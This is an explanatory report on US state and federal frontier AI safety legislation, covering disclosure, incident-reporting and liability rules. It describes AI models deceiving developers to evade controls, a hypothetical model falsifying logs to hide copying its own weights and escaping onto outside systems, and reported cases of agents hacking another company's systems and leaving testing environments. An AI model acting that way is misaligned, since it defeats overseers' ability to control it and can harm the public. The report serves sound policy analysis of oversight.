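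The amended act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but adopts SB 53's $500 million revenue test for the main duties. As in California, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe in detail, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is too capable to release without extra protections, how it guards unreleased models against theft, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally. The act does not stop a developer from releasing a model after bad test results, although breaking a commitment in its own framework would be a violation.

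Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on the attorney general's penalties mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a small one that failed to report.

Hochul had wanted to give companies 15 days to report incidents, as California does. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Like California, New York requires companies to report imminent danger within 24 hours.

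But far fewer events now count as incidents. The theft of weights in the earlier example would be reportable only if it led to death or bodily injury. Lapowsky described Hochul's proposal as requiring disclosure only after harm has occurred, which is nearly true of the final act. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The short deadline does little for most other near misses because developers don't have to report them.

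Some parts of the amended act are stricter than the passed bill. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also file a disclosure statement naming their major owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of enforcement. A company may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing the statement. This requirement resembles licensing, but the act does not expressly let officials reject a filing because a model looks dangerous.

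A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, receives the filings and incident reports. It can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so the disclosure duties could grow without another legislative vote. It can also fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement. The attorney general still brings the larger cases, but the maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

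### What was cut, and who asked

Legislators made the first cuts themselves, before the bill passed. The version Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025 required annual independent audits and protected whistleblowers. The table compares the main provisions across all versions.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 | Who sought the change |
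|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Every year | None | None; developers describe any use of outside assessors | Industry objected, but no company is on record as making the request |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee | None | None | Not established |
| Test for the main duties | Over $100m spent on training compute | Same | Over $500m in annual revenue | Hochul |
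| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | None | Hochul; the tech industry had opposed key provisions she removed |
| Distilled models | Covered | Covered above $5m in computing cost | No separate rule | Not established for the $5m floor; Hochul for the removal |
| Reports of near misses | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Mostly not required | Hochul |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training compute cost | $10m and $30m | $1m and $3m | Not established in 2025; Hochul sought a $1m cap |

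The audit would have had some force, even though the developer would have chosen its own auditor. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and checked compliance with the act's main section, which included the release ban, and the developer would have had to publish the auditor's signed report. Bores still described the audit as one of the bill's four main duties in *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk he gave less than two weeks before the bill passed, so legislators must have dropped it very late.

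Industry pressure is the most likely reason the audit requirement was dropped. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) lists audits among the requirements "most offensive to the AI industry" that were removed during revisions. Bores said in his talk that many big companies were pushing back in private, while trade associations opposed the bill in public. Neither account identifies a company that refused audits, and the bill's sponsors may have dropped them to win votes.

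Under the amended act, a developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and report the extent of their involvement with each new model. The developer could presumably report that they were not involved at all. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that the act leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer. Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, which mandates the audits that New York dropped.

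The December cuts are easier to trace because they were in Hochul's proposal. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had been urging the state to follow SB 53 more closely, and Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the proposal removed key provisions the tech industry opposed. But she may have gone further than some in the industry wanted. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the city's main tech lobbying group, had preferred parts of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California for "reducing patchwork policy".

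Other groups wanted no law at all. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill, and Chamber of Progress told her it lacked "a concrete benefit to public welfare". The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, was the most active. Transformer found that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against New York AI bills. Its Google advertisements about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times. Andreessen Horowitz also helped fund Leading the Future, which targeted the bill's sponsor.

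### Leading the Future's case against the bill

Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, when a caller told him on November 16, 2025, that Leading the Future had chosen him as a target. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* (Bellan, 2025) reported that the group announced its choice on November 17. Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that the group had pledged to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised the figure to at least $10 million.

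Its leaders called the act "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" and said it would slow American progress and help China, Lapowsky reported. They also called Bores's legislation ideological, according to a CNBC report that Newsio reprinted. The relevant text at that point was the version the legislature had passed in June.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has the most support in that text. New York and California would have differed in which companies they covered, their reporting deadlines and their penalties, and only New York would have had a release ban. Still, the New York bill does not appear to have prohibited anything that California required. A developer could have obeyed both laws by following the stricter rule each time and sending its reports to both states. The amended act removes many of these differences.

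The "uninformed" label doesn't fit well with how Bores wrote the bill. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), Bores said he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and another in December, and received edits both times. He received more edits after the bill was published in March, and legislators amended it in May and June. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the tech industry for almost a decade. He told Transformer that some groups had engaged seriously with the drafts, while some Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest edits and later paid to fight the bill. This is his own account, but the text did change substantially between March and June. Hochul called the final wording vague, and that criticism could still be fair.

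The passed bill also involved fairly little bureaucracy. It created no agency, charged no fees and required no government approval. An incident report needed only a date, the reason the event qualified and a short, plain description. The rewrite the industry preferred is more bureaucratic, with a new office, regular filings and a levy on large developers to pay for it.

The strongest argument that the bill could have slowed American progress is that its release ban could have delayed a model, or made a cautious company delay one because its lawyers were unsure what "unreasonable" meant. Leading the Future didn't make this argument in its short statement. The bill's other duties mostly required documents that leading developers were already producing. Startups had little to fear, because a developer counted as large only if it had spent more than $100 million on training compute.

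The act applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever its developer was based. A Chinese company that met the spending test would have had the same duties as an American one for any model it offered there, but none for a model it kept out of the state, so American companies might still have carried more of the burden.

The charge of ideology has the least support in the bill's text, which had no provisions on political bias, speech or what a chatbot may say. The bill had co-sponsors from both parties, and Bores said in his talk that the Assembly's science and technology committee approved it unanimously.

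In December the group began running advertisements in Bores's district claiming that the act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs". The bill's high spending threshold makes it hard to see how it would have crushed many jobs in New York. Axios and Lapowsky both quoted the advertisements but reported no evidence for the claim about jobs.

### Why Bores?

Leading the Future said it targeted Bores for his record on AI, of which the RAISE Act was the main part. The timing suggests another motive. The legislature had passed the bill, but Hochul had until about the end of the year to act on it, so attacking its sponsor could also warn her. According to Fox News, Bores told Rolling Stone that the group wanted Hochul "to be intimidated by the idea they might target her next".

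One of Lapowsky's sources had a similar "gut reaction", that the super PAC had scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations have no impact on government decisions. The timing is inconclusive. The advertisements began the same week Hochul returned her rewrite, so she had probably drafted most of it already. The November announcement came early enough to influence her, but so did months of ordinary lobbying. Bores also had influence, having recently hosted a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

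Bores was also a convenient politician to make an example of. He had sponsored what was then the most ambitious frontier safety bill awaiting a decision, and he was competing in a crowded primary for an open seat. By one account in Axios, he was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. If that is right, the group had little need to spend $10 million to keep him out of Congress. Its attack makes more sense as a message to legislators elsewhere, although it also made Bores much better known. On the day of the announcement, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large tech companies, said the attacks would strengthen his reputation as a champion of AI safety.

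### The sponsors' case

Bores first replied that the group's backers were "telling on themselves" if they feared regulation by people who understood their business, Common Dreams reported. He later told NOTUS that the group's budget was like a venture capital investment whose returns "could be trillions". Both remarks are about his opponents' motives and don't show that the bill was a good one.

Bores argues that competition gives every AI company a reason to cut corners on safety, so government has to set a minimum standard that applies to all of them. AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but he told Transformer that some had since released models without publishing the safety information they had promised. He often draws a comparison to tobacco companies, which knew their products caused cancer and denied it in public.

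Bores largely agrees with his critics that a patchwork of state laws is a problem. He told Tech Brew that 50 states with 50 different rules forever would be "not good", and that he would consider the RAISE Act a failure if it were still the only standard in five or ten years. He told NPR (2025) that Congress should solve this by passing a national standard. But he opposes Congress blocking state laws when it has not passed one of its own.

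Bores has been less consistent about how strict the bill was. He described it to Tech Brew as "light-touch" regulation that required companies to design their own safety plans and follow them. A few weeks later he told NPR that New York had "the only pending real safety standard". The second description better fits the bill as passed, because the release ban went beyond paperwork and would have applied whatever a company's plan allowed.

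When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. The comparison suits that bill better than the amended act, which mostly requires AI developers to explain what protections they have chosen, whereas seatbelt rules specify what a car must have.

He and Bores also argued that the duties were practical. In August 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. In *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025), the two legislators said this proved that claims that such safeguards were impossible were "always a lie". The signatures are good evidence that large developers can write safety plans and report incidents, but weaker evidence that the release ban is practical, since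 agreeing to a voluntary code differs greatly from letting New York's attorney general decide in court whether a model's risk was unreasonable.

After the signing, Gounardes told City & State that New York had "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". New York's law did go beyond California's on reporting deadlines and state oversight, but it ended up matching California's on whether a developer may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, which had been the clearest difference between the two bills.

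## What do California's law and other state bills require?

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety plan, describe each new model and report serious incidents. It does not set a minimum level of safety for models. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. By late 2026 Newsom wanted the state to be able to shut models down. On December 7 California legislators introduced bills that would place state evaluators inside AI companies, give officials emergency powers and pause work on AI that improves itself.

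### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener, who later ran for Congress, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *California's Approach to AI Governance*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists safety protocols, risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's main requirements. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules.

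The final text of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely before training began. It also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The RAISE Act's original release ban used very similar wording.

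The shutdown duty worried companies that release open models, whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control. Opponents still objected that a developer could be sued over what a stranger did with a modified copy. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the bill as imposing strict liability, or liability without fault. This is an overstatement, since liability under the final text depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

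OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and several trade groups opposed the bill, as did some California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier models. Anthropic criticised an early version but told Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) said the bill fell short of "a flexible, comprehensive solution" to catastrophic risks. In his veto message, Newsom objected that it regulated models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

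Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, but that is an argument for a broader law. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. The bills differed most in what they required of developers, and that probably mattered more to Newsom than which models they covered.

On the day of the veto, Newsom named three academics to help lead the state's work on AI safeguards: Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had publicly opposed SB 1047. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the resulting working group recommended in June 2025 that near-term priorities include transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 was an attempt to write those into law. The newsletter calls SB 53 the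 "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which the centre's advocacy arm had co-sponsored. SB 53 was much easier to pass, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records a Senate vote of 37 to 0 for an earlier version.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Some of its duties apply to every frontier developer, including one that has only started to train a model above the compute threshold. Others apply only to large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold.

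| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report for each new model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summarise risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Same |
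| Models used inside the company | No regular report | Send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Also none about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against protected employees | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum penalty | None specified | $1 million per violation |

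A developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new model, and must also publish one when it substantially modifies an existing model. Companies may put the information in a system card, the technical document that many of them already release with a new model, so the requirement adds little work for developers whose system cards were already thorough.

The framework required by California's law must cover much the same subjects as New York's, including the risk that a model used only inside the company gets around the company's oversight. But the statute requires the developer only to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, so the developer decides the substance.

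*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group co-founded by Brad Carson, who also founded Public First. It argues that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. It adds that a company can abandon a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. This is mostly right, but a developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders would find out. The state cannot reject those reasons.

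ARI also expects the state to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases, because no outsider has to check whether companies keep their promises. The law's closest substitute for outside checks is its protection for employees who report problems. A developer may not punish or silence a protected employee who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but a sales engineer who came across the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

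The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage, with some exclusions. Dangerous information doesn't count if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. For example, a model's explanation of a poison doesn't count if a library book explains it in the same detail. The act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

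Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue test, though a developer that broke several rules could owe more. The penalty section names only large developers, as New York's does, so it is unclear what a smaller one risks by ignoring the law.

### What must a developer report when a model evades its controls?

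Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is using a frontier model to write software on a restricted internal network. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its security team discovers that the model has been connecting to outside computers. The RAISE Act will have been in force for two months by then, so the company has to check both that act and California's law.

If a model evades a company's controls or monitoring and nobody has been hurt, both states require the company to report the episode only if the model did this by deceiving the company and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

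The answer therefore depends on what the model did to avoid detection. If it found and used an open connection, and the logs showed every step, it deceived nobody. If it altered the logs to conceal a shortcut on a coding task, it deceived the company, but lawyers could reasonably argue that this shows no higher risk of mass harm. That argument would be much harder to make if the model had altered the logs to conceal an attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server.

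| What the company discovers | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The model left its network openly and hurt nobody | No report required | No report required |
| The model falsified logs to hide an attempt to copy its weights | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by March 16 | Report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on March 4 |
| In addition, the escaped copy is disrupting hospital equipment and patients may die | Also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on March 2 | Also report the imminent danger by 9 a.m. on March 2 |

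New York's deadline could arrive even sooner. Its 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days start at discovery. If an engineer had seen strong evidence at 9 a.m. on the previous Friday, the New York report might be due at the moment the security team confirmed the incident. However, New York's act might not apply to a model that the company had built and used only in San Francisco.

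California's incident report is about as short as the one in the RAISE Act's original text, but it must also state whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with identifying details removed, so the public might first learn of an incident from that summary. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

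In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that examined SB 53, says it is unclear whether the threshold required companies to report this or any other incident in the past year. Her page on a new bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says that much of what the public knows about these incidents came from companies' voluntary disclosures.

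The act lists a cyberattack by an unsupervised model as dangerous conduct, but it counts the resulting harm as catastrophic only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Below those thresholds, the duty to report depends on proof of deception and on how lawyers interpret "materially increased" risk.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The suit alleges that the company lost control of models it was developing and did not promptly disclose this and related incidents, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* says OpenAI is accused of failing to secure and monitor models during testing.

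### Two companies' bills in Illinois

In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators considered who should pay after an AI catastrophe, a question that SB 53 mostly does not address. OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing proposals, as Munis (2026) reported in April in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced on February 4, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). It would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covered models that cost more than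 $100 million in computing to train, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026).

The word "recklessly" limits when a developer would be liable. Someone injured by a company's carelessness can ordinarily sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Recklessness usually requires more, such as knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. If a developer forgot to run a standard test and its model then helped someone make a weapon that killed 200 people, that might be negligent without being reckless, and the developer would not owe damages. The shield also started at 100 casualties, so the developer could have been liable if the same mistake had led to only 20 deaths.

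Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on a company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". Weil has worked with legislators on bills that would increase AI developers' liability, so he already favoured the opposite policy, but he described the bargain accurately. The company would receive near-total protection in return for publishing a plan that the bill had no means of enforcing.

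The bill also offered an easier way to qualify for the protection. According to BillTrack50, a developer would count as compliant if it agreed to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had agreed in 2025 to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, so it might have qualified with little extra work.

OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. A better argument for limiting liability is that developers of general-purpose tools can't foresee every misuse, so the threat of unlimited damages might keep useful models off the market. But a cap on damages, or a defence for companies that took reasonable care, would solve that problem without protecting careless companies.

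Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The company supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic had a commercial reason to support this liability rule, though that doesn't make it a bad one. The rule would probably have cost Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic's terms require its chatbot users to be adults.

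Neither bill became the state's frontier AI law. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires annual independent audits, in mid-2026. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, had given OpenAI's bill only a slim chance of passing because of Illinois's record of strict technology laws.

### California's December 2026 bills

Newsom proposed a much stricter policy on November 18, 2026. His recommendations, published in Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), call for baseline safety standards set by the state and independent testing while companies train and deploy models. They would also let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. SB 1047 would have required developers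 to be able to shut down their models, but it would not have let officials order an emergency shutdown. Newsom attributed the new plan to federal inaction, and his office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments.

Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills when the new session opened on December 7. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would amend SB 53 and close several of its gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, reports in *RTFB*, a detailed reading of it, that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. That would cover a model the size of Llama 3.1, which is well below the current threshold. The heavier duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so a well-funded lab with no sales could no longer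 avoid them.

AB 1 would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it, and would add recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks they must consider. It would also expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include events like those of the summer of 2026. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours instead of the current 15 days, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. In the earlier example, the San Francisco developer would have to report the falsified logs by Tuesday morning instead of the middle of the month.

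The bill's most unusual feature is the embedded evaluator, an independent overseer whom the state would assign to a large developer, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. An evaluator on site could watch decisions being made and object before a model's release, whereas an annual auditor sees the records a company has kept. State assignment would also prevent developers from choosing the friendliest evaluator. Embedded evaluators would still face a shortage of agreed tests, and one who spent years at the same company might come to share its views.

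AB 1 would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release, or force a company to disclose information about an incident. This would give officials power over individual models, which SB 53 did not. AB 1 still wouldn't require licensing, because developers could release a model without permission unless the state intervened.

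Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, tries to control the pace of AI development directly. Developers would publish independently verified monthly reports on how they split their computing power among research, safety and serving customers. If the Office of Emergency Services found that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control over it, the office could cap the computing power used for research, require a minimum share for safety work and delay the internal use of new models that automate AI research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

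A company could comply with a cap on the share of its computing power used for research by buying more computing power instead of doing less research. For example, a company that uses 60 of its 100 units for research and faces a 40% cap could cut research to 40 units. It could also keep research at 60 units and buy another 50 to serve customers, which would make research 40% of its total. A laboratory with few customers would not have that option. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, is worried about proportional caps, though the bill might also permit limits on the speed of progress itself. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. That risk remains, since the agency that would apply the bill is best known for responding to fires and earthquakes.

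The last two bills in the main package are from Senator Jerry McNerney. SB 11 would impose a temporary moratorium on recursive self-improvement. The other, apparently SB 13, would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators set up under an earlier law, presumably McNerney's own SB 813, which made outside assessment voluntary. When Newsom signed the state's auditing bills in September, CIO Dive described this kind of system as the first step if AI audits ever became mandatory. Within three months, McNerney proposed making such oversight mandatory. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) adds that the package would create safety standards and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI.

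The moratorium's scope will depend on how it defines self-improvement. If the term covers only a model that builds its successor with no human input, a company could avoid the pause by having one engineer approve each step. If the term covers any use of AI in building AI, the moratorium would stop ordinary work at every large developer, because their programmers already use AI tools. Becker's bill avoids some of this difficulty by limiting computing power, which is easier to measure than human involvement.

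Bonta, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, another advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, are sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27. Some OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees have praised the bills, speaking for themselves and not for their employers. Newsweek, White and Focal News reported no position from any AI super PAC in the first two days. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to sign any bill that passes. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Becerra, like Newsom, has expressed support for new AI safety measures.

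## What would the FRONTIER Act require?

The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill that would make the largest AI developers publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and hire government-licensed evaluators. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not set a minimum level of safety for releasing a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. In November, Trahan published a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

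### Three versions in six months

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to LawAI, a think tank on AI law. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the AI model Mythos and its cybersecurity capabilities persuaded her to take part.

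The 269-page draft covered much more than frontier models. Its other subjects included the workforce and cybersecurity, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would also have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into law. The House Democrats' commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed it.

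Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier part on its own, as H.R. 9925. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, responsible for carrying it out. The sponsors cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public registry of developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They also narrowed the preemption clause so that it would override only state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports. The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

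Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan's November revision no longer preempts stronger state laws but still relies on private evaluators. They say Trahan is still discussing the revision with Obernolte. The July text remains the only version with formal support from both parties.

### Which developers would it cover?

The July text sorts developers into three tiers based on their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of their affiliates. Developers in each tier must also fulfill the duties of the tiers below it.

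| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A safety framework; a yearly audit; summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
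| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

A developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, much as it would under California's SB 53. This gap is smaller than California's because the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold is $50 million over three years, compared with $500 million in a single year under SB 53.

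The Under Secretary could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense as training runs grow. But if better methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to it.

### Publishing, auditing and reporting

The transparency report is what the industry calls a model card. As under SB 53, a developer must publish one with each new or substantially changed model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and any catastrophic risk assessments. If a developer releases a model confidentially for security reasons, it can send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.

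A large developer would also need a risk-management framework, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. As in California, the developer would have to publish and follow its framework, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements. Those requirements would make it harder for a company to publish an empty framework.

Every year an outside auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

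Large developers would also have to register with the Under Secretary, name their major owners and pay a fee. They would be barred from developing or operating a frontier model without a current registration, and could be penalized $10,000 for each day they did so. New York's amended RAISE Act has a similar rule.

The incident rules are stricter than those of either state. A developer has 72 hours to report once it has good reason to believe that one of these things has happened:

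- someone has gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, changed them or stolen them
- the developer has lost control of a model
- a model has deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk
- a catastrophic risk has caused actual harm.

Only the last of these requires any harm. The San Francisco company whose model openly left its restricted network and hurt nobody would not have to file a report in California or New York. Under the FRONTIER Act it probably would, because losing control of a model is enough by itself, although the bill does not define "loss of control". Reports of imminent danger are due within 24 hours, as in both states, and go to a law enforcement agency.

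These reports would stay confidential. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Starting in January 2028, Congress would get a yearly summary with the names removed.

Penalties reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a company that ignored a duty for a year could owe $365 million.

### How independent verification would work

The yearly audit checks only whether a developer keeps its promises. For the very large developers, the bill also has an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator with a federal licence, judge whether those promises are good enough.

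An applicant for a licence submits a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

The evaluator then judges whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls the benchmark for assessments. A developer meets this benchmark if it has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given how likely and how large each is.

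Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model will bring $300 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so on the simplest reading the model passes. Many people would want the chance of such a disaster reduced first, whatever the benefits. The test also allows more risk as a model becomes more useful, and the benefits may go mostly to the company and its customers while everyone bears the risk. The bill gives no method for estimating the benefits or the expected damage, so two licensed evaluators could disagree about the same model.

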